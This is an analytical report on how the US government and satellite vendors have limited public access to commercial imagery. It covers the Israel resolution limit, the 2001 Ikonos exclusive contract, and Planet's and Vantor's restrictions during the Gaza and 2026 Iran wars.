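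US vendors' licences also restrict what customers may do with their images, so by the standard of the licence argument, much American imagery would not be commercially available either. The purchases that Zerbini and Fradley had made cast doubt on the claim that little was for sale, and NOAA did not publish its method. According to *Endangered Archaeology in Gaza*, an article by EAMENA, the Oxford project where both men had worked, NOAA had anonymously approached retailers in the United States instead of asking Airbus what it sold in Europe. EAMENA does not name its source. If the account is right, NOAA looked for foreign images in the market where sellers were most likely to believe that they could not offer them.

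### The 2020 finding and the limit in 2026

Mimi Kirk of Al-Shabaka pressed NOAA about the 2018 review at a public meeting of its advisory committee in June 2019, and NOAA agreed to reconsider. Brothers counted 12 commercial operators in eight foreign countries whose satellites had a resolution finer than 2 metres. NOAA contacted 16 operators and resellers, this time asking for sample images. Five sold images of Israel at such resolutions, seven did not, and four gave an unclear answer or none. NOAA obtained 12 samples and had each independently analysed twice. The analyses found that the true resolution differed from the advertised one by less than 6 centimetres on average. The finest sample had a resolution of 0.4 metres, which became the limit on 21 July 2020.

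NOAA attributed the change to the growing number of foreign systems. More had appeared, but Pléiades had been selling images of Israel since 2012 and Kompsat-3A had been in orbit since 2015. How NOAA checked availability probably changed more between the two reviews than the supply of images did. Five sellers out of 16 is also a small share for "readily and consistently available", which suggests that the phrase leaves a lot of discretion to whoever applies it.

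The new limit applied to both new and archived images, so vendors could in principle reissue two decades of pictures they had coarsened. It also allowed old spy photographs to be declassified at a higher resolution. Neither happens automatically, and Fradley expected to have to keep pressing for both. Free platforms have been slow to add sharper images. When EAMENA counted the scenes on Google Earth Pro since 2004, it found 93 high-resolution scenes of the old city of Sana'a in Yemen but only 12 scenes of any kind for Gaza City, including four high-resolution ones added after the 2020 change. The old limit is only part of the reason, since Google and its suppliers also choose what to update, and some withheld images of Gaza during the war that began in 2023.

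The limit in August 2026 is 0.4 metres. The rule in force still uses the latest published figure, and no later finding appears to have replaced the one from July 2020. The limit does not affect Planet, whose sharpest images are less detailed than that, but Vantor has to reduce the resolution of its best ones. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists, who studies nuclear programmes, told NPR in 2023 that there was no longer a "huge difference" between what he could see of Israel and of the United States.

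There is a fair case for lowering the limit again, because Pléiades Neo has photographed Israel at 0.3 metres since its launch in 2021. However, EAMENA reports that NOAA has been unwilling to reconsider it. A worldwide price list for 0.3-metre images would not be enough to compel NOAA to act, because the agency wants proof that customers can readily buy such images of Israel in particular. NOAA also disregards images from countries that restrict the resolution vendors may sell, so a foreign government's restriction can help keep the American one in place.

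### A limit that depends on someone proving it obsolete

Critics argue that the amendment no longer protects Israel. Al-Shabaka's *The US Law Restricting Satellite Imagery of Palestine-Israel* points out that Israel publishes free high-resolution images of all the territory it controls. But a government can leave military sites out of the images it publishes and need not keep them current, so this does not refute the security argument. It does suggest that blurring a whole country hides far more than Israel considers secret. The stronger objection is that the limit is never stricter than what NOAA believes foreign companies sell, so an adversary who can pay a foreign company loses little. The limit most hampers people who rely on free platforms or American archives.

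The Commerce Department made a similar criticism of such limits in general in the notice that introduced the current regulations. It argued that a restriction that loosens only after foreign companies catch up leaves US vendors "no better than tied for first place". It dropped most permanent conditions for that reason but had to keep the one on Israel because only Congress can repeal it.

The limit is tied to foreign supply, but it does not adjust automatically. Somebody has to notice the foreign images, prove that they are on sale and persuade the regulator to act, and the present rule sets no deadline for the regulator. US vendors have the most to gain commercially from a looser limit, but they need the regulator's goodwill. After Pléiades images arrived in 2012, it took eight years and a campaign by two archaeologists to change the limit.

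Commerce could also publish a coarser limit if foreign companies stopped selling sharp images, because the rule on Israel refers only to the latest published figure and nothing in its wording prevents an increase. The condition also covers archives, so US vendors would then have to stop selling sharp images that they have been free to distribute since 2020.

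## Governments as buyers: exclusive purchases and cancelled access

A government that wants images kept off the market can buy them instead of ordering the vendor to withhold them. Most government purchases leave the images on the market, because under an ordinary licence the buyer gets a copy and the vendor keeps the original in its archive, where other customers can buy it too. LaFleur (2003), in *Government, media focus on commercial satellite images*, quoted Mark Brender of the US vendor Space Imaging as saying that the more the government bought, the more was available to everyone else.

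A purchase reduces the supply of images available to others if the contract reserves the satellite's time or forbids the vendor to sell the images to anyone else. A satellite is over a region only briefly and can point at only one place at a time, so a customer who reserves the whole pass leaves nothing for others to order. An exclusivity clause can also cover images that the vendor has already taken. The buyer can pay the vendor enough to make up for the lost sales. Simpson, in *Coverage of Terrorism*, calls this practice "preclusive buying" and traces it to at least the First World War. Later buyers used it to keep tungsten from Nazi Germany.

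### The Ikonos contract of October 2001

When US air strikes on Afghanistan began on 7 October 2001, Space Imaging's Ikonos was the only commercial source of satellite images with a resolution of about 1 metre. The company had been selling pictures to newspapers and broadcasters for $500 each, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *U.S. military takes over satellite photos of Afghanistan* (2001). Its exclusive contract with the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), the Pentagon's mapping agency, took effect the day the strikes began.

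NIMA paid $1,912,500 a month for exclusive rights, according to Aviation Week's *Shutter Control*. Patterson's *For Their Eyes Only* (2001) reported that it also paid $20 per square kilometre for the images, with a minimum of 10,000 square kilometres. The total cost was therefore at least $2.1 million a month. AFCEA's *Commercial Imagery Aids Afghanistan Operations* quotes the main clause, under which Space Imaging "will not sell, distribute, release, share or provide" the images to anyone else. NIMA could pass them to coalition partners and humanitarian organisations. The exclusive rights applied retroactively to every Ikonos image of the region taken since 11 September. The contract also covered a second country, which Patterson could not name and Brender later identified as Pakistan.

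The first period ran to 5 November, and NIMA renewed the contract for another 30 days. UPI (2001) reported that the agency would keep the images from the public until at least 5 January 2002. Two months of fees and the minimum order of images come to about $4.2 million. The Pentagon did not keep the images off the market for long, though Patterson wrote that its rights were perpetual. On 26 February 2002, Secrecy News' *Office of Strategic Influence May Fold* (2002) reported that the contract had expired and Space Imaging was offering the withheld images to all customers. By then, images from mid-September had been off the market for about five months.

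Pentagon officials said they made the deal to assure access to the satellite and to keep the Taliban from using images that news organisations might publish. Ikonos images were also unclassified, so the military could share them with new allies without revealing what its spy satellites could do. The intelligence expert Jeffrey Richelson told UPI that the contract gave the Pentagon about 15% more imagery.

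The need for more imagery explains why NIMA bought satellite time and copies of the images, but not why it bought exclusive rights to images taken between 11 September and the start of the contract. Those images required no further satellite time, and NIMA could already buy copies under an existing agreement, so the exclusive rights served only to stop others from seeing them. Hiding the military build-up from the Taliban was a legitimate reason to do that, but the contract treated pictures of US forces and pictures of bomb damage the same.

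The timing of the purchase is in dispute. Duncan Campbell of the *Guardian*, in a report reprinted by Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, wrote that the Pentagon decided on the purchase on 11 October, after reports of heavy civilian casualties near the town of Darunta, and backdated it to the start of the bombing. Space Imaging's chief executive, John Copple, told AFCEA that the company had opened the talks and that the two sides had been discussing a volume discount since August. Both accounts could be true, since talks about a discount might have become an exclusive deal after the casualty reports appeared. Campbell names no source for the date, and Copple had an interest in presenting the deal as ordinary business.

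### What the public could not check

Darunta is the clearest example of what the public lost. The Pentagon maintained that its raids had hit Taliban training camps, while others reported that the raids had killed many civilians in a nearby settlement. Ikonos could have shown which buildings the bombs had destroyed, and so whether they had hit the camps, the settlement or both. Campbell suggested that it could also have shown bodies on the ground, but this is doubtful because a person lying down covers less than one square metre, or about one pixel.

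When Simpson wrote, Space Imaging had released only one before-and-after comparison from Afghanistan, which the Pentagon had cleared. It showed an airfield near Kandahar that a strike had wrecked without damaging nearby homes. The comparison may have been accurate, but with only one example, cleared by the military, nobody could tell how typical the strike was.

Older images remained on sale, and one cast doubt on a strike the Pentagon had presented as a success. Early in the campaign, American television repeatedly showed a Pentagon video of the strike, on what appeared to be military jets at Kabul airport. Tim Brown of GlobalSecurity.org, a research group that publishes satellite images, found an Ikonos picture from 18 months earlier with the same aircraft in exactly the same positions. He concluded they were derelict cargo planes.

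The purchase was more effective because France acted at the same time. FlightGlobal reported that the French government had forbidden Spot Image, a French vendor, to sell its 10-metre images of Afghanistan. Simpson found one remaining source of current, fairly detailed images, the Eros satellite, run by a company with Israeli state ownership. Its images had a resolution of about 2.5 to 3 metres and went on sale roughly two weeks after capture.

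A second American satellite was also about to end the Ikonos monopoly. On 18 October, DigitalGlobe launched QuickBird, which could take more detailed pictures than Ikonos, and expected it to be ready in mid-January 2002. NIMA would have needed a similar deal with DigitalGlobe to keep its control over high-resolution images for much longer, but an agency spokeswoman told Patterson that, as far as she knew, NIMA had not approached the company about one.

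### Why nobody had an order to challenge

The Radio-Television News Directors Association had promised to go to court the first time the government used shutter control, but the purchase gave it nothing to challenge. The government had issued no order, and Space Imaging, which had the most direct claim to have been silenced, had agreed to the deal and called it good business. Newsrooms had no right to make a private company sell to them. The Congressional Research Service saw a further advantage for the government, because a contract preserved the vendor's income, while an order could have done the vendor severe financial harm.

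Simpson quotes Ernest Miller, a writer for Yale's *LawMeme* newsletter, who called the contract "shutter control by means other than those enumerated in the current regulations". The regulations required senior officials to agree that security or foreign policy was at risk, and the contract let NIMA, a mapping agency, achieve the same result without such a finding. This is a good argument that the government avoided its own safeguards, but it would have been difficult to win in court because NIMA routinely bought commercial images and had real uses for them. A court would probably have had to find that the military purpose was a pretext.

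Campbell argued that pictures of bombed Afghan bases would not have revealed the position of US forces. If so, the government had a weak case for ordering those pictures withheld, which made an exclusive purchase contract more attractive.

### How much vendors depend on government money

A large customer can influence a vendor without buying exclusive rights. BlackSky, a US company that sells frequent high-resolution images, had revenue of $106.6 million in 2025. US federal agencies provided 43% of it, foreign governments 54%, and commercial and other customers less than 3%.

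The US share of BlackSky's revenue fell from its 2024 level of 60% because US agencies spent $15.5 million less and foreign governments spent $20 million more. The company still depends as much on governments overall, even though it relies less on Washington. Three foreign customers, each in a different country, together provided 46% of its revenue, so losing any one of them would reduce that revenue substantially.

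Planet has a broader market. In the quarter to April 2026, it earned $17 million from commercial customers and $16 million from civil government, according to Alta Grove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026). Its total revenue was $94.2 million, which the article wrongly gives as the figure for defence and intelligence. Subtracting commercial and civil government revenue leaves about $61 million, or 65% of the total, for defence and intelligence. Governments worldwide therefore provided roughly 82% of Planet's revenue. Vantor is privately owned and does not publish comparable accounts.

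Newsrooms and human rights groups belong to the small category of commercial customers, which also includes insurers and commodity traders. A vendor loses little money by turning away newsrooms and human rights groups, but it could lose a large part of its business by offending a defence ministry.

Governments also still buy satellite capacity in bulk. During the same quarter, Planet Labs signed a one-year contract worth at least $10 million to provide dedicated capacity to a foreign defence and intelligence customer. Such a contract doesn't necessarily stop Planet from selling images to others, but they presumably cannot use the reserved capacity to order new ones.

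The main US buyer is the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs the country's spy satellites. It buys optical images from BlackSky, Planet and Vantor through a programme called the Electro-Optical Commercial Layer. Breaking Defense's *Commercial ISR satellite operators petition Congress to reverse NRO cuts* reports that the budget request for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, sharply reduced this programme and removed all funding for a separate programme to buy commercial radar images. The NRO's budget is classified, and the companies did not give a dollar figure for the cuts.

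On 16 June 2025 six companies, including all three optical suppliers, asked the congressional committees to reverse the cuts. They argued that US commanders and allied militaries relied on the images and that the cuts would hand leadership of the industry to China. BlackSky's chief executive said that Congress approved funding for the optical programme (Via Satellite, *BlackSky’s Growth Contracts in 2025 for Second Year*, 2026), but this does not establish whether it restored the full amount or saved the radar programme.

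Government money pays for much of the satellite fleet that monitors use, so a large cut could eventually leave them with fewer satellites to buy images from. The dispute over the cuts also gives vendors a reason to stay on good terms with officials while the next budget is under discussion. No public evidence shows that any vendor has traded away monitors' access to images for funding, but a vendor could take its funding into account without officials mentioning money.

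### Access that a government pays for and can cancel

Some allies and researchers get commercial images without buying them, because the US government pays the vendor under a licence that allows sharing. These users have no contract of their own to enforce, so the government can end their access while the vendor keeps selling to everyone else.

In March 2025, after President Trump paused aid and intelligence to Ukraine, the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's accounts on an online platform that offered unclassified commercial images bought by the US government. The satellites continued to photograph the war, and the suspension did not itself prevent Ukraine from buying images with its own money. But an army that uses images every day cannot easily arrange a replacement while it is fighting. According to CJR, the episode increased other governments' interest in having their own satellites.

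The Conflict Observatory depended on US support in a similar way. The State Department set it up in 2022 to gather evidence of possible war crimes in Ukraine, and Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab used satellite images and other open sources to trace Ukrainian children taken to Russia. In 2025 the Trump administration ended the funding for this work, but no law or licence condition prevented the lab from studying Ukraine.

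Research of this kind is expensive to replace. At the Vantor list prices quoted earlier, new images of 50 sites every week would cost $2.1 million a year, excluding analysis. A cut also disrupts work that needs a continuous record. If researchers stop ordering images of a site for six months, they can fill the gap later only if another customer ordered some during that time, or if Planet's less detailed daily images are sufficient.

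A government that cancels funding can describe the decision as a saving, without having to claim that the images endanger anyone. The grant agreement may give the recipients some protection, but it doesn't protect the newspapers, prosecutors and families who relied on their findings.

### Whether an exclusive purchase could work in 2026

The US government did not repeat the Ikonos purchase when it invaded Iraq in 2003. Brender told LaFleur that Israel, France, Japan and India had launched high-resolution satellites and that it would be difficult to sign enough contracts to keep all the images off the market. The American broadcaster CBS obtained hundreds of satellite images during that war and showed bomb damage in Baghdad within hours.

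An exclusive purchase would be harder to repeat in 2026, but the government could afford one, at least from US vendors, although Kruczek (2026) calls a repeat "financially absurd" in *When Washington Closes the Shutter*. Planet's revenue averaged about $31 million a month in the quarter to April 2026, and BlackSky's averaged about $9 million a month in 2025. The government could match both companies' worldwide revenue for about $40 million a month, and exclusive rights over one region should cost far less. In September 2001 the Pentagon asked for $1 billion to buy commercial images, according to the Congressional Research Service.

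The number and nationality of the suppliers would be a bigger obstacle. In 2001 NIMA needed exclusive access to only one satellite, owned by a willing American company. Planet alone now has more than 200 satellites, and at least six other vendors operate in the United States. A buyer would also have to deal with the dozen foreign operators NOAA counted in its 2020 review of the Israel limit.

| Supplier | What it offers | Main obstacle to a US exclusive purchase |
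|---|---|---|
| Planet | Near-daily images of almost all land | Existing customers, including foreign defence agencies |
| BlackSky | 35 cm images, up to 15 visits a day in the best conditions | Foreign governments provide more than half of its revenue |
| Vantor | Images at about 30 cm | Existing customers |
| Capella, Iceye's US arm, Satellogic and Umbra | Radar or optical images | Four more contracts to negotiate |
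| Airbus, South Korea's SI Imaging Services and other foreign vendors | Images finer than 1 metre from several of them | The vendors, and possibly their governments, would have to agree |
| Chinese vendors | Images of US forces during the Iran war | The US has sanctioned three Chinese firms and has little to offer them |
| Sentinel-2 | Free 10-metre images | Nobody can buy exclusive rights to free public data |

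BlackSky also sells complete satellites to governments that want to own and operate them, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2025. A contract with BlackSky would not give a buyer control of a satellite that belongs to another state.

A complete buyout is therefore unrealistic unless other governments cooperate, as France in effect did in 2001. A partial one could still do a lot of damage. An exclusive contract for Planet's images of a single region would remove the region's only near-daily commercial record, which foreign vendors could not recreate afterwards. The government would have to negotiate only with Planet, with which it already has a contract. It might not even have to pay, since Planet agreed in April 2026 to withhold its images of the Iran war when the government asked.

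## Imagery withheld without an order: Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Planet's April 2026 agreement is the widest known case of a vendor withholding imagery without being ordered to, but vendors had already done so for Gaza and Ukraine. They can delay new images, obscure part of the frame, remove images from the archive, limit who may order or buy them, or release only selected images.

### Ukraine: open release in 2022 and a memorandum in 2024

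Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, publicly available satellite images helped convince many sceptics that Russia was preparing to attack, according to Semafor's *Satellite companies are restricting Gaza images* (2023). Maxar, now Vantor, later claimed that its pictures had disproved Russia's justification for the war. Publishing the images carried little commercial risk because they supported the US government's own warnings of an invasion.

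The same images could also help Russia find Ukrainian forces. In May 2024 Ukraine announced that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory, CJR reports. Ukraine did not name the companies, so a monitor who cannot get a recent image of a Ukrainian town cannot easily tell whether the memorandum is the reason.

US law does not let a foreign government veto sales of images of its territory, but Ukraine got something close to a veto by asking for limits. This is the easiest of the three cases to defend, because the country was under invasion, the images were of its own land, and it announced the request.

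### Gaza, October and November 2023

During the war in Gaza, a *New York Times* story, which Semafor dates to 19 October 2023, used commercial satellite images to show the positions of tanks belonging to Israel, a US ally. A person familiar with the issue said the level of detail in such stories had concerned US security officials. The three main vendors then restricted their images in different ways.

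| Vendor | Dates in 2023 | Resolution | What customers received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet, SkySat | From 22 October | 50 cm | No images of Gaza through the platform |
| Planet, PlanetScope | 30 October to 1 November | About 3 m | No images of northern Gaza |
| Maxar | Early November | Not reported | Images for some newspapers, after a delay |
| Airbus | Up to 5 November | Not reported | No images of Gaza |

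Planet removed some images of Gaza from its web application and shared others with interested newsrooms through a Google Drive folder. Several subscribers showed Semafor PlanetScope images in which large blocks of solid colour covered the strip, while the surrounding land was visible in detail. On 3 November the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* each published Planet images taken two days earlier, so at least some customers could get images that Planet had selected.

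Planet did not explain the restrictions. A spokesperson said that images had to pass quality thresholds before publication and that the company's procedures were not specific to the region. That account is hard to reconcile with the blocks of colour, because a technical fault is unlikely to follow a territory's outline. Planet had also told some subscribers that it might modify archive images during active conflicts.

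There was a sound reason to withhold the sharpest images, since at a resolution of 50 centimetres an analyst can count tanks and see which way they point. The case for withholding 3-metre images was weaker. A tank covers only about three pixels at that resolution, and even coarser images show the tracks and cleared ground that columns of armour leave. Within days the *Times* had used free Copernicus images to analyse Israeli troop movements.

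Airbus's silence shows that a vendor outside US licensing may also withhold images, though Semafor gives no reason for the silence. People with knowledge of discussions at several vendors said the companies were unsure how much to release while staying on good terms with the US government, which was also a major client.

### Planet's restrictions during the 2026 Iran war

The war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. In its first week, newsrooms used commercial images to report several things that the Pentagon had not yet disclosed or disputed. On 2 March, before the Pentagon had given details of the strike, CNN published a picture of the operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. A day later, the *New York Times* published a first survey of damage to US bases. Planet's restrictions began on 6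 March.

| Date in 2026 | Planet's rule | Area of interest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | New images delayed by 96 hours | Gulf states, Iraq and adjacent conflict zones |
| 9 to 11 March | Delay extended to 14 days | All of Iran and nearby allied bases added |
| 4 April | Indefinite hold on images since 9 March, with case-by-case release | Most of the Middle East |
| By 3 July | Images since 9 March restored for nearly 800 sites | Iran only, according to the BBC |

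Sources differ by up to two days on the date of the second step. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) dates the customer note to 9 March, AFP's *US satellite imagery firm announces blackout on Middle East war pics* (2026) puts the announcement on 10 March, and CJR says Planet told customers on 11 March. The 9 March date is the most convincing because a Planet spokesperson gave CBS News the note. Sources also disagree about when the indefinite hold began. CJR says 8 March "local time" and AFP says 9 March. Both could be right if Planet used Universal Time, because 9 March in Universal Time began on the afternoon of 8 March in California.

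It is unclear whether a government asked Planet for the March delays. Planet told customers that it had consulted experts inside and outside government, and a spokesperson said that the change did not result from "a directive or requirement from any government", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. That wording does not rule out a request. Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access* reports that Planet denied any request or pressure, but BBC's *More than 50 Iranian military bases damaged in US strikes* reports that the Pentagon asked the company in March to restrict new images.

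In April, Planet told customers that the government had asked all imagery vendors to withhold images of the area indefinitely, and it expected the policy to last until the conflict ended (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Michigan Public reported that the announcement came the day after a plane went down in the war, while open-source investigators were trying to locate events during an Iranian internet blackout.

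The indefinite hold stopped new images and was backdated to 9 March. Under the 14-day rule, images taken between 9 and 21 March were due for release by 4 April. If Planet had kept to that schedule, the hold also removed from the archive about two weeks of images that Planet had already judged old enough to be safe. Customers who had downloaded them presumably kept their copies, but nobody else could check work based on them against the originals.

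Planet said that it would still release individual images for "urgent, mission-critical requirements or in the public interest". Some did get out, including a picture of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September. It reached the press through Reuters and illustrates *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, a November article by Abdel-Ghani (2026).

Case-by-case release, like tasking (ordering a satellite to photograph a chosen site), helps only newsrooms that already know where to look. It also lets the vendor decide what is in the public interest, and Planet has not published an account of the requests it refused.

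### Vantor's different account

Vantor also restricted images of the Middle East in March, but it described the restrictions as its own long-standing policy. During conflicts, it may limit who can order new images or buy archive images of areas where US, NATO and allied forces are operating, or that adversaries are attacking. A spokesperson told The Spokesman-Review that Vantor decided on these controls independently and that no government mandated them.

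Journalists in Vantor's News Bureau programme were exempt from delays, but Vantor said it had never given news outlets images of US, NATO or allied forces. The war pictures it published mostly showed damage to Iranian sites, and its occasional releases of images from the Gulf stopped within days of early March, according to CJR. Whether or not Vantor meant to favour one side, newsrooms could thus get its pictures of what the United States had hit in Iran much more easily than pictures of what Iran had hit at American bases.

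Planet wrote in its email that the government had asked all vendors, but Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. *It probably will start a precedent* (Gohd, 2026) quotes a later statement in which Vantor said only that its controls were not a response to "a specific U.S. government request". Officials may not have approached Vantor because its policy already did what they wanted, or Planet may have overstated how widely they had asked. BlackSky declined to comment to CJR, and Iceye, Satellogic and Capella did not reply, so the number of vendors that received the request is unknown.

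Limits on ordering new images can do more lasting damage than a delay in releasing them, because Vantor's satellites mostly photograph what someone has ordered. If Vantor stops newsrooms and researchers from ordering images of a town, and no government or other approved customer orders them, there will be no picture of that town to release after the war.

### What reopened in July and what stayed closed

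In early July, Planet restored access to roughly 250,000 high-resolution images of Iran, Israel National News reported. Images from the first days of the hold had been unavailable for nearly four months. Israel National News describes destruction at all of the nearly 800 sites the restored images cover, but LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site that cites the same BBC analysis, says only that Planet reopened images of 800 sites, which is the safer reading.

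In the images, the BBC and analysts at the defence intelligence company Janes found wrecked ammunition depots, missile sites, aircraft hangars and shipyards in the areas of Isfahan and Bushehr. At least 60 facilities at one air base near Isfahan appeared heavily damaged. Jeremy Binnie of Janes said the damage was consistent with what the United States and Israel had reported about their campaign.

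According to LB.ua, Planet's restrictions remained in force for most of the Middle East, including Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza. A 5 July report in SatNews, a trade publication, that Planet had rolled them back across the region therefore appears to be wrong. SatNews also attributes the original restrictions to "administrative directives", for which there is no public evidence.

Later reports support LB.ua. In late August, Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026) described continuing problems for journalists covering Iran and Gaza. In November Abdel-Ghani, summarising a *New York Times* video, listed wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon as restricted. On 30 November Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that Planet's limits covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. On 2 December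 NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), also citing the *Times*, reported that companies were still limiting access to images of the Middle East. None of these reports includes a map of the area of interest, and Planet declined to tell the BBC how far the restrictions extended.

Planet restored access to images that largely confirmed American and Israeli claims about damage to Iran's military. The areas that stayed restricted included those where US bases had been attacked and where Israel was fighting. This pattern fits a policy of protecting troops, since the United States and its allies had bases and soldiers in the Gulf, Israel and Lebanon and far less to protect in Iran, but it fits a policy of avoiding embarrassment equally well.

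### What the Minab investigation would have lost

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iran says 175 people died. The strike came a week before Planet first delayed its images, so newsrooms could still get them at the normal speed, which AFP says is within hours of a satellite's pass.

CBS News compared Planet images from before and after the strike. The images showed destroyed buildings inside a neighbouring naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and a hole in the roof of the school, which was a separate building. This made it likely that the school was one of several targets hit in the same attack. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reports that other teams used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had struck the school, and videos to identify the missile as a Tomahawk.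 The satellite images alone could not have identified the missile.

President Trump denied that the United States was involved. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the strike was under investigation and added, "Open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen." GIJN noted that by 6 April numerous news organisations had reported that a US military investigation found the United States responsible, although CJR reported in May that Hegseth had told Congress the inquiry was still open. If the earlier reports are right, outsiders with purchased images and public videos reached the same conclusion as the military weeks earlier.

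Planet's later rules would have slowed that work. With a 96-hour delay, an image taken on the day of the strike would have come out on 4 March, and with a 14-day delay, on 14 March. The indefinite hold, as Planet applied it to Iran, would have kept the image back until early July. Even the 96-hour delay is longer than the 24 to 72 hours that the investigator Benjamin Strick considers most important.

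Strick told CJR that Planet's images were central to documenting structural damage and disturbed ground at Minab because nobody could get to the site. Without them, he said, the strike risked becoming "a contested claim rather than a documented event". Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, told GIJN that a delay mainly makes investigators less certain in the short term, so they have to qualify their findings until they can see the site.

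For an event as well known as Minab, Gonzalez's description is probably the better one. There were videos and witnesses, and other vendors or free satellites could have supplied some of the missing images. But when nobody films an event, a monitor may never learn that there is anything to check. During the indefinite hold, BBC Verify used older Planet images and foreign vendors to record damage at 51 Iranian military sites, which it considered likely to be a partial count. The July release covered nearly 800 sites. Some of those may not have been damaged, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they give some idea of how much remained unchecked.

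Aid agencies also lost information. In the BBC Verify report *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure*, Oxfam's humanitarian lead said his staff had used satellite images to check whether water systems they could not visit in Gaza were still working and to plan which equipment to bring in. Amir Farhand, who founded an Australian mapping platform, told the BBC he had seen a "massive spike" in fake satellite images during the war. The hold removed many of the genuine recent images that could have exposed these fakes.

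### What a delay protects and what an indefinite hold adds

Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a former US Air Force captain, argued for restrictions in comments to the BBC. He said Iran has little satellite surveillance of its own, so it relies on Russia, China and whatever it can get from commercial vendors. American and European images, he argued, would help it choose targets and check whether its strikes had worked.

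The two uses call for different restrictions. An image's value for targeting depends on whether the target can move. A picture of parked aircraft or a mobile air-defence battery may be useless after a day or two, so a short delay removes most of the danger. Withholding new images of a fuel depot or a fixed radar does little to hide it, because older images in vendors' archives already show its position.

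Damage assessment is a better argument for a longer delay. An attacker who learns that a missile missed a radar can fire again, and that information stays useful until the defender moves or repairs the equipment. Images taken over several months can also show where aircraft usually park and how quickly crews repair a runway. A two-week delay would not fully protect against either use of the images.

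But the damage-assessment argument supports withholding imagery of particular bases while they are in danger, and is a poor reason to hide a whole region. Abdel-Ghani reports that the restricted area included places where US forces were not officially stationed. Planet also referred to allied personnel, which could justify restrictions around Israeli troops in Gaza and southern Lebanon, but hardly over every town and farm there.

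Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies accepted the case for a delay. He told CJR that two weeks "solves the targeting problem" but that he was not sure an indefinite hold did. He guessed that the reason for the longer hold was embarrassment over what open-source reporting had revealed. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation told Gohd that the measure seemed to affect the American public's understanding more than the battlefield.

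No published document establishes the motive, but the Pentagon restricted information about the war's damage in other ways. According to Minval Politika's *Пентагон засекретил ущерб от иранских ударов даже для Конгресса*, an article based on reporting by *The Atlantic*, the Pentagon refused in October to let Senators Chris Murphy and Joni Ernst visit Al Udeid, a base in Qatar that Iran had struck. It also did not answer questions from the Congressional Budget Office, so the office used open sources to estimate the equipment losses at $1.9 billion or more. Keeping two senators away from a base does nothing to stop Iran from targeting it, which makes Lair's guess more plausible. It does not prove the guess, because the Pentagon could have had other reasons, such as the senators' safety.

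CJR found no evidence that Iran had used American vendors' images. Reuters reported only that some space specialists thought Iran could be getting commercial images, possibly through US adversaries. Public evidence would be scarce even if Iran had used them, because an Iranian buyer could use a front company, and an intelligence agency that discovered the purchase would probably keep it secret. The lack of evidence therefore weakens the government's case but does not refute it.

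The evidence that Iran had other sources is stronger. Iran itself published satellite images of damaged bases, and multiple outlets reported that it received targeting data from Russia and images from China. A European satellite photographed the damage at Al Dhafra Air Base in the United Arab Emirates on 15 March, while Planet's 14-day delay was in force, and the Associated Press distributed the picture (Arab News, *Satellite images begin to show damage wrought by war*).

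The hold did little to hinder Iran if it could get equivalent images elsewhere. Ollie Ballinger, who researches conflicts with satellite images, argued in Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) that Iran can turn to Chinese satellites, while researchers are left without reliable access. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the Office of Space Commerce, made a similar point about China to the *New York Times*, according to NEWSru.co.il. Their argument is strong but incomplete, because an army at war benefits from a second source of images, especially a daily one. On the public evidence, a delay of days or perhaps two weeks was a reasonable precaution. Nobody has publicly made a comparable case for the eight-month delay over Gaza and Lebanon.

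### Why a request is hard to contest

A request is not subject to the procedural requirements for a limited-operations directive. The government has not published the April request or identified the official who made it, so anyone contesting it would first have to prove what was requested. Most of the departments and agencies that CJR approached declined to comment, and the others did not respond.

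Court challenges to US agencies usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts generally review only final decisions that have legal consequences. A request that a company may refuse normally has no legal consequences.

The First Amendment offers a better route, because the Supreme Court has treated some informal pressure on private companies as censorship. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors stopped selling the books, and the publishers sued and won. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously allowed the association to pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop it as a customer. In both cases the party that sued was not the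 one officials had pressured, which is encouraging for a newsroom that has lost its images.

Under these cases, an official may try hard to persuade a company to do something but may not coerce it by threatening punishment in order to suppress speech. Lower courts look at the message's wording and tone, whether it mentioned consequences, whether the recipient took it as a threat, and the official's power over the recipient. The US government licenses Planet and buys its images, so it has considerable power over the company. Nothing public suggests that an official mentioned a licence or a contract when asking for the hold.

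Bill Greer, a former Maxar project manager who co-founded the non-profit satellite service Common Space, thinks the distinction means little in this industry. He told the BBC that Planet's compliance was "driven by commercial incentive structures, not legal mandates", and that when a company's regulator is also its largest customer, it is hard to tell a voluntary act from an involuntary one. In *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), Ballinger also says such requests have influence because the government is the biggest customer. This explanation of vendors' behavior is persuasive, and the share of their revenue that comes from governments supports it. It falls short as a legal argument, however, because a company's wish to please a customer is not evidence that the customer threatened it.

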